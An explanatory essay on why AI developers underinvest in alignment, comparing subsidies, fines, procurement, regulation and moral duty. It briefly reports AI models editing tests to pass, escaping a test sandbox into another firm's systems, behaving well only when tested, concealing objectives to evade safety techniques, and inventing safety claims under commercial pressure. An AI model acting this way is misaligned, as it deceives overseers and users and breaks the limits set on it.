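# Paying for AI alignment or requiring it: subsidies, procurement, regulation and moral duty

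## Why companies underinvest in alignment, and the ways to change that

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do some of this work but spend far more on making their models more capable. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether anything needs to be done about this, and what. Some expect customers to want aligned systems and pay for them. Others want governments to subsidise the research, large buyers to require alignment work in their contracts, or legislatures to make it compulsory. Some hold that developers owe this work to the public whether or not anyone pays for it. They are all responding to the same economic problem, which is easiest to see from the perspective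 of a company deciding what to fund.

### Alignment, safety and capabilities

Suppose a company has a model that writes software. Engineers who find a training method that lets the model handle much longer programs, or do the same job at half the computing cost, are doing capabilities research. If the model has learned to edit the tests when a program fails them, researchers who train it to repair the program instead, as the user wanted, are doing alignment research.

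Safety research is broader than alignment research. It covers any research intended to lower the risk of harm from AI systems, including work done in case alignment fails, such as building a monitor that checks what an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) is about to do and blocks dangerous steps. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a monitor of this kind on its own agents. In August 2026 the monitor blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion agent decisions, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

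Capability research and safety research compete for the same chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, capability research that advances the frontier, and safety research that builds knowledge to reduce later hazard. The two kinds of research are much harder to separate in a laboratory than in the model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, call the boundaries fuzzy, and a later section discusses how much trouble this causes.

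### Why the private return is too low

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for offensive hacking skills when the models escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment for the test, and got into the systems of the code-hosting firm Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, describes the breach as one of two events that led OpenAI to slow down its training. The breach was a small, clear example of what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision, because Hugging Face had not decided to run the test. A company weighing a safety project will count the harm it would suffer itself, such as lost customers and lawsuits, but it has no commercial reason to count harm that falls only on others.

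In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) argue that developers keep immense rewards from powerful AI while the public bears the gravest "tail risks", which are unlikely but very severe outcomes, including malicious exploitation and loss of human control.

Copying lowers the return further. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) sets out the standard argument that, in research of any kind, the first inventor pays a fixed cost that imitators avoid and earns none of the profit from later breakthroughs that build on the invention. A published alignment method is close to what economists call a public good, because one developer's use of it leaves no less for the others and nobody can easily shut them out. The company that developed the method therefore bears the whole cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit.

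Capabilities research would have the same problem if companies couldn't keep it secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside evaluator's study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Secrecy protects the private value of a capabilities result, but it destroys much of the public value of an alignment method, because a rival that never learns the method may release a dangerous model. A developer with an alignment method therefore has to choose between sharing it, which saves rivals the expense of developing it, and keeping it secret, which leaves the public exposed to the risks of rivals' systems.

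Time pressure also discourages investment in alignment. Bryan and Teodoridis describe firms that race to market regardless of the safety risk, because the first to arrive gains an advantage and does not pay if the product turns out to be dangerous. In August 2026, after the breach and after tests of an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk. It stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models bound for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Constantin reports that Anthropic did not see a need to slow down. Whatever the merits of either decision, a two-week pause gives rivals that keep training time to catch up or move ahead.

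It is hard to say how strong this pressure is. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. According to the headline of the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Anthropic weakened its responsible scaling policy because of competition. Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, explained the policy as a promise to stop building if the tools outran the company's ability to control them. However, OpenAI did pause while competitors were close by. In theory, too, more competition is not always worse. Bryan and Teodoridis cite a model by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in which firms care about both profit and morality, and customers want the best product for the price. Fierce competition makes it harder for the scrupulous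 firm to win a sale, but it also shrinks the profit that any firm could have made by behaving badly, so scruples cost less. Bryan and Teodoridis consider it unclear in advance which effect is stronger in AI.

### The alignment tax

Researchers use "alignment tax" or "safety tax" to mean the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. After the breach, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work that adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of whatever it covers, and said it would not bill customers for this. A covered job that needs $50 million of compute would cost about $60 million, with OpenAI absorbing the difference. (The 20 percent figure is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20 percent of its compute to alignment.) The two-week pause was also an alignment tax, in the form of lost time.

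Some alignment work carries no such cost, or more than repays it (a "negative alignment tax"). Programmers notice when a coding model tampers with their tests and switch to a competitor, so a company that fixes this may well earn back the expense. Bryan and Teodoridis expect that more controllable AI could emerge as a by-product of companies competing on tasks like coding assistance, even if none of them cares about control for safety's sake.

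Customers pay for what they can observe and what affects them. Few can tell whether a model would behave as well if nobody were monitoring it. And a customer whose own work is going smoothly has little reason to pay more for a model that refuses to help somebody else break into a hospital's network. Much of the disagreement between those who trust the market and those who do not is about how much of alignment customers will not pay for, and whether the dangerous failures lie in that part.

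### One project under each instrument

Suppose an alignment project would cost a company $10 million, bring in $6 million from customers who value a better-behaved product, and be worth $100 million to the public, mostly by preventing harm. The company would lose $4 million, so it doesn't do the project. It would make the same decision if the public benefit were ten times larger, because it considers only its own costs and revenue.

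If the government offers a 25 percent subsidy, it pays 2.5 million of the project's 10 million cost. The company would still lose 1.5 million, so it doesn't go ahead. With a 50 percent subsidy, the company pays 5 million, earns 6 million and makes a profit of 1 million, so it does the project. The break-even rate is 40 percent. A smaller subsidy isn't enough to make the project worthwhile, and every dollar above that rate only adds to the owners' profit.

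A legal requirement also works. The company spends 10 million on the project, earns 6 million and loses 4 million, which its owners bear unless they can pass it on in higher prices. Taxpayers pay only for enforcement. A fine for skipping the project has the same result if it exceeds 4 million. If the fine is only 3 million, the company saves a million by skipping the project and paying the fine, and the public gets 3 million in revenue instead of a benefit worth 100 million. The 4 million threshold assumes that inspectors catch every company that breaks the rule. If they catch only half, the fine has to exceed 8 million.

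Large buyers can also close the gap by paying more for a product that includes the work. If a government department or a bank adds 5 million to a contract for this purpose, the company gains 1 million instead of losing 4 million, and the buyer bears the cost. But the buyer gets only part of the 100 million benefit, so it too may prefer to wait for someone else to pay. Finally, the company's owners may decide that they owe the project to the public and accept the 4 million loss, although this puts them at a disadvantage to competitors who don't feel that duty and keep the money.

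| Instrument | Company's result if it does the project | Its result if it does not | Does the project happen? | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 million | 0 | No | The public forgoes the benefit |
| 25 percent subsidy | −1.5 million | 0 | No | The public forgoes the benefit |
| 50 percent subsidy | +1 million | 0 | Yes | Taxpayers: 5 million |
| Legal requirement | −4 million | Not permitted | Yes | Owners, or customers through prices: 4 million |
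| Fine of 3 million | −4 million | −3 million | No | Owners pay the fine; the public forgoes the benefit |
| Fine of 5 million | −4 million | −5 million | Yes | Owners, or customers through prices: 4 million |
| Buyer pays 5 million extra | +1 million | 0 | Yes | The buyer: 5 million |
| Moral duty | −4 million | 0 | Only if the owners accept the loss | Owners: 4 million |

Let S be the money, in millions, that the company receives only if it does the project, and F the money it loses only if it does not. The company goes ahead when its own benefit of 6 million plus S and F exceeds the cost of 10 million, or S + F > 4. A subsidy and a fine that are each too small on their own can therefore be enough together. For example, neither a 25 percent subsidy nor a fine of 2 million is enough alone, but together they come to 4.5 million and the company does the project. Taxpayers then pay 2.5 million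 of the 4 million gap between cost and benefit, and the owners pay the other 1.5 million.

In practice, a government does not know what the project would earn, and the company has a reason to understate it. If the true figure were 11 million, the company would have done the work anyway and the subsidy would have achieved nothing. The part of the subsidised work that would not have happened without the subsidy is called additionality. An error about the public benefit is worse. If the project were worth 1 million to the public instead of 100 million, the 50 percent subsidy and the 5 million fine would each still lead the company to do it, at a cost of 10 million for a total return of 7 million. Racing against competitors can also widen the company's funding gap. If the project delays a release and the delay costs the company 5 million in lost sales, the gap grows from 4 million to 9 million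 and the 50 percent subsidy no longer closes it.

"Who bears the cost" is also less settled than a table suggests. When a rule forces a developer to put more compute into safety research, the developer can take it from customers or from capability research, and Gan compares the two. Taking it from customers worsens service now but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays those capabilities, which hurts customers later but gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. In Gan's baseline case, moving compute early from customers to safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent with a less pessimistic starting point. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so the results illustrate the trade-off and are not a forecast.

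### What developers spend on safety

According to Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, "tens to hundreds of times" more money goes into making AI systems powerful than into making them safe. The best recent figure from inside a developer suggests a ratio at the bottom of that range or below it, at least for one company. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers how the company allocates its compute. IT之家 reports that safety research took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, and about 12 percent within AI-based research and development alone. Everything else therefore received roughly 16 times as much compute as safety by the first measure and about 7 times as much by the second.

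Anthropic regards its figures as conservative because of what they leave out, and the share depends heavily on what is counted. The figures exclude work that improves both safety and capability. If a tenth of the compute went to such work (a hypothetical number, since the company gave none), counting it would raise the share from 6 percent to 16. They also exclude the compute for safety classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. OpenAI's monitoring overhead is similarly hard to classify, since it certainly serves safety, but much of it goes to running a safeguard rather than to research. Safety research also often needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so a share of compute can understate the people and attention devoted to it.

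The 6 percent gives only an upper limit in dollars. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that had gone to research and development, and if the July week was typical, safety research as Anthropic defines it would have used about 600 million dollars of compute in the quarter. The real amount must be lower, because the total includes the cost of serving customers, to which the 6 percent does not apply.

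Counting safety researchers is an unreliable way to measure investment in alignment when a company combines safety with other research. The count then depends on who classifies the staff. OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president in July 2026, as its head of safety left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

Outsiders can measure how much of a company's published research is about safety. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a Gemini language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no. A regression on these labels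 showed the share of safety work rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. Finke called the Anthropic trend very robust and the biggest surprise in the data.

Finke warns at the start of the forum version that the measurement, though accurate, has a doubtful link to what it is meant to capture. Finke also notes that the confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, which weakens any ranking of the companies. Blog posts and papers count equally, although the three companies publish very different things and OpenAI seems to have a higher standard for posts. Finke suggests weighting each output by the research effort behind it and using a larger sample.

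Readers raised two further problems. One pointed out that the count had missed a separate alignment blog, the only place many of Anthropic's safety posts appear, so the company's apparent decline may partly reflect where it publishes. Finke accepted the point. Another objected that frontier developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, while DeepMind freely publishes its scientific work. The missing blog makes Anthropic's safety share look too small, but the unpublished capabilities research makes every company's share look too large, and nobody outside the companies can say which error is bigger.

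Finke names a much better measure, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine companies on their safety practices across six areas. No company scored above a C+ in the summer 2026 edition. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. The grades rest largely on public documents, and only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which adds that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. Finke suggests that a fresh look at current output might rank Anthropic level with OpenAI. That can be true despite Anthropic's lead in the index, because the index grades policies and disclosures as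 well as research, whereas Finke counted titles.

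## The view that markets will reward alignment on their own

Suppose, as before, that an alignment project costs a company $10 million and brings in $6 million from customers. People who trust the market expect that revenue to grow. Customers want a model that does what they asked, and the more work they hand over to it, the more they stand to lose when it doesn't. Once the revenue exceeds the cost, companies will do the work without a subsidy or a law, for the same reason they fix any other fault in a product.

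*Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, a 2025 post from the company AE Studio, argued to American policymakers that alignment research probably helps a company stay competitive. Many of them had come to associate "safety" with compliance costs and lost market share, and at a summit in Paris that winter Vice President JD Vance had called for a turn from "AI safety" to "AI opportunity". AE Studio had set out the idea of a negative alignment tax about five months before that post, in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, partly in response to a forum encyclopedia that treated a tax of zero as the best possible outcome.

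The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the technique to make models less toxic and dangerous. According to the post, the leading developers adopted it mainly because it made models much better at tasks and conversation, and a developer that gave it up today would fall behind. The post quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic reported that its alignment work "actually enhance[s] the capabilities of large models". It also lists ten more recent techniques, and a later section discusses whether they count as safety research.

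RLHF is good evidence for part of the claim. No law required it, yet practically every major developer uses it. It had the advantage, though, that users noticed the difference within minutes.

*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* uses "windfall" for a safety approach that also brings a company short-term gains, and argues that companies optimise among the taxes and windfalls they already know about. On this view, commercial interest will spread a good method once it exists, but somebody has to discover it and tell companies about it first. AE Studio holds a similar view and wants government funding for neglected research, so the argument doesn't rule out government intervention.

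### What the price of solar power shows

The post's title comes from a comparison with renewable energy. For decades most people regarded clean power as an expensive luxury. The cost of solar has fallen from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, and in many regions solar and wind now cost less than fossil fuels, so buyers can choose them without caring about the climate. In 2015 Georgetown, Texas, a traditionally conservative city, moved to fully renewable electricity because a cost-benefit analysis found wind and solar cheaper and more stable in price over the long term.

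But solar needed more than the market to become cheap. The post itself credits "deliberate R&D, policy support, and scaling effects", and later recommends that governments imitate feed-in tariffs, which guarantee producers of solar power a price for their electricity. Other people paid for the expensive years before buyers who wanted only cheap electricity took over. That sequence supports an early subsidy at least as well as it supports waiting for customers. It also took some forty years to get from the $100 watt to Georgetown's decision, and a company that expects much more powerful models within a few years cannot assume that alignment has that long to become cheap.

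Even if solar had needed no help, there would be a further difficulty. A city that buys solar power for its price also gets the clean air, since the same panels provide both. An AI developer, however, can pay for some parts of alignment and not others. It can pay for the training that stops a model from tampering with a programmer's tests, and skip the research on whether the model would behave differently if it believed nobody was watching. The training earns money and the research mostly doesn't, so making the profitable kind of alignment cheaper doesn't guarantee the other kind.

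### A model of who pays for safety

The solar comparison gives little indication of which companies would pay for alignment or how much alignment work they would do. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works this out for a simple industry in which one provider develops a language model and several competing companies build products on it. In the running example, these companies are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. When that happens, the agency loses reputation or faces a penalty, but the provider suffers no harm in the basic version of the analysis.

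The provider first decides how much safety data to collect and train on. Each client then bargains with the provider over an access fee. Next, each client decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally the clients compete for customers by choosing how much to sell. Each company maximises its profit at every step, knowing what has happened so far and anticipating what the others will do next.

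A client's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / N^β, where N = k + (n + 1)^ρ.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost when the model has had no additional safety training. N is the effective amount of safety data, which combines the client's own examples, k, with the provider's, n. The exponent β determines how quickly accidents fall as data grows, and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data carries over to the client's business.

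Suppose that a is 40 cents per enquiry, b is 10 cents, and β and ρ are both one half, so that both exponents are square roots. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

| Provider's examples (n) | Agency's own examples (k) | Effective data (N) | Cost per enquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 cents |
| 0 | 99 | 100 | 41 cents |
| 9,999 | 0 | 100 | 41 cents |
| 9,999 | 300 | 400 | 40.5 cents |

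The first 99 effective examples save nine cents, and the next 300 save half a cent. An agency benefits as much from 99 of its own examples as from 9,999 of the provider's, but the provider's examples help every client at once. If an example costs the same whoever collects it, and there are more than 101 clients, it is cheaper for the industry if the provider collects 9,999 examples than if each client collects 99.

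The provider has a reason to invest in safety even though accidents cost it nothing. A safer model saves its clients money, so they can pay more for it, and the provider captures some of the saving through its fee. Its share depends on its bargaining power and the type of fee. A fee per token (the unit of text in which providers bill) raises the client's cost on every sale. Tsoy finds that the provider therefore earns more, and invests more in safety, when clients instead pay a subscription that covers the running cost plus a fixed sum.

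Competition among the clients pushes their own investment above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. A client with lower costs can take bookings from its rivals, which is a gain for that client but only a transfer within the group. In Tsoy's formulas, five clients selling fairly similar products (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), with β at one half, would each aim for about 2.4 times as much effective safety data as would maximise the group's profit.

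This is encouraging, but profit is a low standard for the public to adopt. Tsoy also compares the result with what he calls "market welfare", which adds the value consumers get from the products but leaves out the harm they suffer in accidents. When an appendix includes that harm, the best level of investment can rise or fall, because more safety prevents accidents but also lowers costs and increases sales, and some accidents remain however much data the companies collect. Adding competitors does not always help either. As rivals enter, profits shrink, so each client has less to protect and its target falls.

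The provider may invest too little because its clients keep part of the value of its safety work. If it has half the bargaining power, charges subscriptions, and ρ is one half, it collects only a quarter as many examples as it would under a coordinated plan. As long as clients add data with or without coordination, they make up the shortfall, so the finished product is just as safe but costs more to make safe. If the provider collects so much data that clients add none, its choice alone sets the level of safety, which can be above or below what would suit the industry.

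If a provider does too little, its clients would be willing, as a group, to pay it to do more. But each client negotiates separately, after the provider has already invested. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the provider might help, so even an economic model based on profit leaves some room for public money. Competition from other providers or from freely downloadable models should mainly lower fees and leave investment much the same.

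Tsoy's model covers "lower-impact errors" and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, which greatly limits how the result can be used in the wider dispute. Chatbots give bad legal advice often enough for a company to learn how quickly more data reduces it, and the agency that deployed the chatbot pays for the errors. But there is no record of accidents in which a model escapes its developer's control, so β cannot be estimated for them. Most of the loss from such an accident would fall on people outside the supply chain, and it could be far more than any of the companies could pay.

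### What customers have paid for

Sellers report that ordinary reliability brings in business. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability", and described "synergies" between the company's safety work and models that appeal to large firms. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his claim is consistent with how consumers answered a survey in June 2026.

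Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Among people who ranked both assistants being compared, 59 percent placed Anthropic's Claude above ChatGPT for trustworthiness and 66 percent placed it above Google's Gemini. Yet Claude was the main assistant of only 7 percent of users, against 58 percent for ChatGPT and 25 percent for Gemini, which suggests that trust does not decide the market.

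Thirty-four percent of Claude's users were on a paid plan, compared with 32 percent of ChatGPT's and 18 percent of Gemini's. This is hard to attribute to trust, because Claude also handled a third of coding tasks, which suggests that many people came for the programming. Trust also seems to follow use. Of the people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41 percent put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 percent of its users. Some of that gap may come from experience and some from people choosing a product they already liked.

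Trust in the survey was also closer to careful handling of personal information than to alignment. Zou offered respondents hypothetical plans with different prices and data policies, and they put the highest value, $11.20 a month, on keeping human reviewers out of their conversations. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) found real willingness to pay for privacy in an experiment where participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. Those who used the personalised AI service bid more than the label was worth to them in economic terms. The researchers warn that the guarantee removed all uncertainty, which many real labels cannot do. No developer can currently offer such a guarantee for alignment.

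Business customers may even want a model that their own customers would not. *The Missing Red Line* (2026) tested how models behave under commercial pressure. The models behaved safely without the pressure but often gave harmful answers under it, and most became no more cautious as the stakes rose from minor to critical. The researchers counted 124 cases in which a model invented safety information, such as calling a product "clinically tested" without any basis, and 37 in which it steered people away from medical professionals. The experiment shows how a seller could profit from a model that serves the seller well but the patient badly, though it does not show that companies look for such models. Unlike Tsoy's travel agencies, which pay for their chatbot's mistakes, a seller keeps the money if its false claim goes undetected.

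### What investors and insurers have rewarded

Anthropic's reputation for caution has not kept investors away. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* reports that the company was valued at $965 billion in its most recent funding round and is rumoured to be targeting $2 trillion for its stock market listing. It is impossible to say how much of this is a reward for safety, since the same investors are buying a share of very fast revenue growth. Morningstar's analyst calls safety central to the brand. But investors would also bear any alignment tax, and the analyst advises them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models.

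Anthropic describes safety as a commercial risk in several places in its filing for the listing. It warned of "political backlash" over its stance on AI safety, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The company had refused to give the American government permission to use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports its warning that the resulting dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. The dispute was more about permitted uses than alignment research, but customers who avoided the company because of it would not be rewarding caution.

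Critics think Anthropic's IPO filing was written for people who would rather not hear about costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay real costs for safety. He attributes slower growth in the third quarter largely to a period when its models compared less well with rivals' in practice, which suggests that customers were choosing on performance. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so this emphasis is unsurprising, but it means that ordinary financial disclosure won't put a price on an externality.

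Anthropic's founders did not leave safety to investors either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a company legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Such safeguards would be less necessary if shareholders reliably rewarded safety.

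Insurers could in principle give companies an incentive to be careful that shareholders do not. Lower premiums for careful companies would give them a reason to guard even against accidents that have not happened yet. This works only for losses that insurers can cover, because without a policy there is no premium to reduce. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that "no single insurer", and possibly not even the whole industry together, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

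### Ford, Volvo and the seat belt

The car industry has been trying to sell safety for longer, with a failure and a success within three years of each other. In 1956 Ford ran a safety campaign called Lifeguard and offered seat belts for an extra $9, but gained no competitive edge. Henry Ford II is said to have complained about the executive behind the campaign, "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars."

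Three years later Volvo made the three-point belt standard and let other manufacturers use the design. Arbel (2026) tells both stories in *Catalytic Regulation* and credits Volvo with more foresight. Its rivals competed on horsepower and styling, while Volvo understood that buyers also cared about safety and reliability, and it became one of the best-known car brands in the world. Volvo says seat belts have saved more than a million lives.

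Volvo's success shows that a reputation for safety can be worth having, but not that the market would have put seat belts in every car. One company can do well with the buyers who care most about safety while the rest of the industry sells to everyone else. Other carmakers could copy Volvo's three-point belt for free from 1959, yet federal law did not require seat belts in new American passenger cars until 1968, and wearing a three-point belt took decades to become normal. Arbel uses the story to argue for tax credits and government purchasing, which suggests he didn't think Volvo's example was enough.

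Most of Ford's customers did not count safety as a reason to choose a Ford, even though their choice was easier than the one facing a company buying AI today. They could see the seat belt, they understood what it was for, and it protected the person who paid the $9.

### Failures that customers cannot see

The case for relying on the market is weakest for rare disasters, because a single buyer will hardly ever observe differences in risk that matter a great deal to the public. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster at any given client in a year, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A client has a 99.9 percent chance of a year without a disaster using the first model and a 99.99 percent chance using the second, so no purchasing department could tell from its own experience which is safer. Across a thousand clients, though, the first model has about a 63 percent chance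 of causing at least one disaster during the year, and the second has about a 10 percent chance.

A defender of the market can answer that customers don't need to test AI models themselves. They could rely on independent evaluators, as car buyers rely on other people's brake tests, and large customers could insist on good results. This is a fair answer for faults that a test can reveal. Deception is harder to catch, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass, and the customer will pay the same price for it as for an aligned one. Nolan reports that Anthropic said in its filing that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". If the developer is unsure whether its models are aligned, a customer reading the test results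 can't be much surer.

*Here are some different things you might have clustered as "alignment tax"*, a reply to AE Studio's earlier post, distinguishes the average effect of alignment work on a model's usefulness from the extra difficulty of building a safe transformative AI instead of a dangerous one. The average effect can be positive, as it was with RLHF, even if the safe system is still harder to build. The fact that alignment work has made models more useful so far is therefore weak evidence of what a company would have to give up when the danger is greatest.

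AE Studio concedes much of this in a footnote to the "clean energy" post. It considers methods like its ten examples "highly unlikely to be sufficient" for systems more intelligent than people, and accepts that better capabilities may give models more ways to evade oversight. One reader replied that the argument then depends on the unstated assumption that nobody will build an unaligned superintelligent system with current methods before better ones are available. A defender answered that the timing is uncertain and that it is better for alignment to advance in the meantime. The reader would have agreed if the timing were fixed. But alignment research that pays for itself by making models more capable may also lead to dangerous systems sooner, and companies will do more of this research if it is more profitable.

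## The view that governments should subsidise alignment research

If customers will pay only $6 million towards a $10 million alignment project, the most direct remedy is for the government to pay the other $4 million. Governments already subsidise many kinds of research in this way. Even a careful company loses part of the value of a safety method when its rivals copy it, so the case for subsidies doesn't depend on developers being reckless. Supporters differ mainly over whether the money should go to developers as tax breaks or to outside researchers as grants.

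### A credit that the government can take back

The fullest tax proposal is in a 2026 law review article by two law professors, Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel. They propose a tax credit for AI safety research, which would directly reduce a developer's tax bill. The government would also reclaim tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the proceeds on public safety programmes. Buyers of secure AI products would get a credit too, which the next section covers. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel expect the package to "make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable". They chose the tax code partly for political reasons. The White House treats AI as a race that America must win, and they think ordinary regulation is largely unavailable because it seems to hold back only American firms.

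An earlier draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025), relied more on punishment and listed escalating tax penalties as a separate mechanism. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, describes surcharges for preventable risks, such as releasing a system that foreseeably harms critical infrastructure. A company would also have to repay its tax benefits if one of its systems later failed badly. The credit would cover alignment research, testing against attacks, work to make a model's decisions transparent, and training staff in secure design.

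The threat of having to repay a credit discourages safety work most at the developers whose systems are most likely to fail. Suppose the $10 million project from the earlier example earns a $5 million credit, and the company sees a 10 percent chance of a later failure that would cost it the credit. If the project does little to change that chance, the credit is worth $4.5 million on average and the project is still profitable. If the chance is above 20 percent, the credit is worth less than the $4 million the company needs, so it drops the project. The surcharges in the 2025 draft would not have this problem, because a company could not avoid them by declining the credit.

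Narotzki would spend the repaid money on independent research and on better safety benchmarks, which the tax authorities could later use to judge claims. This is attractive in principle, but the fund would stay empty until something went wrong, and even then repayment would raise no more than the unsafe developer had received. A government that wanted steady public research would have to pay for it out of ordinary revenue.

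### Whether a rich company needs the money

In his essay on catalytic regulation, Arbel argues that a credit would influence frontier developers even though they can raise billions, because it would change how a research director assigns the next team of engineers or cluster of chips. As evidence that developers put other work ahead of safety in these decisions, he cites OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent of its compute to a safety team, which by his account received 1 to 2 percent.

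He is right that wealth doesn't make a company indifferent to a subsidy, since even a rich company avoids projects that lose money. But safety research may have to compete with more profitable work. Suppose the company could instead spend the $10 million of computing on a capabilities project that earns $12 million. If it has enough chips for both projects, a 50 percent credit is still enough. If it has to choose, the safety project must match the capabilities project's $2 million profit, which takes a credit of $6 million, or 60 percent. So the claim about the next dollar holds best when the two projects are already close in value. When chips are scarce and capabilities research is very profitable, a modest credit may change few decisions.

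### The Orphan Drug Act

Arbel's main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which Congress passed because drug companies neglected rare diseases, which had too few patients to repay the cost of developing a drug. The Act gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of testing drugs for these diseases in people (Congress cut this to a quarter from 2018). It also barred regulators, for seven years after approving such a drug, from approving the same drug from a competitor for the same disease. A disease generally counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States.

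By the usual count, only about ten drugs for rare diseases reached the market in the decade before the Act. Regulators approved hundreds in the decades after it, and Arbel credits the Act with creating a category of treatment that the market had effectively abandoned. The companies were already well funded, so the Act is a good precedent for his point about the next dollar.

The Orphan Drug Act is weaker evidence for a tax credit on its own. Biology advanced greatly over the same decades, so some of the drugs would have come anyway. The seven years of exclusivity may also have mattered as much as the credit, or more. A credit lowers the cost of developing a drug, but exclusivity raises what the company can earn from it, and companies have charged more than $100,000 a year for some orphan drugs. The AI proposals include no equivalent to exclusivity. The Americans for Responsible Innovation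 plan, discussed next, would require companies to publish what they find, which helps the public but gives rivals the results for free. Arbel partly recognises this gap. He suggests letting companies patent safety methods but obliging them to license the patents to everyone at modest royalties, so that the inventor earns something and the method still spreads.

Companies also learned to use the Act for drugs that treated common diseases. Humira was already on sale for rheumatoid arthritis when its maker won orphan approvals for rarer conditions, including a form of juvenile arthritis. It became the best-selling drug in the world. Other companies sought orphan status for a small group of patients within a larger disease. This was legal, and patients with the rare conditions gained evidence that the drugs worked for them, but part of the public money went to products that already had a large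 market. A developer could similarly claim a safety credit for a narrow reliability project whose results mainly improve its best-selling model.

The Act had a clear endpoint, because a company had to show drug regulators that its drug worked before selling it. According to Narotzki, the 2025 draft conceded that AI safety has no such endpoint. It proposed starting with broad categories of spending that the authorities can verify and refining them as the field matures, on the ground that waiting for perfect measures would favour capabilities research in the meantime. This is a reasonable way to start, but the credit would reward a company for spending on safety research whether or not the research made anything safer.

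### A credit of 25 percent

In March 2025 the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a more specific plan in a two-page memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*. The memo calls for a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. The eight qualifying areas are alignment, safety (meaning robustness and fail-safe mechanisms), security against attacks, transparency, governance, data privacy, fairness, and collaboration between people and AI. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the credit with advice from other agencies, and it would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

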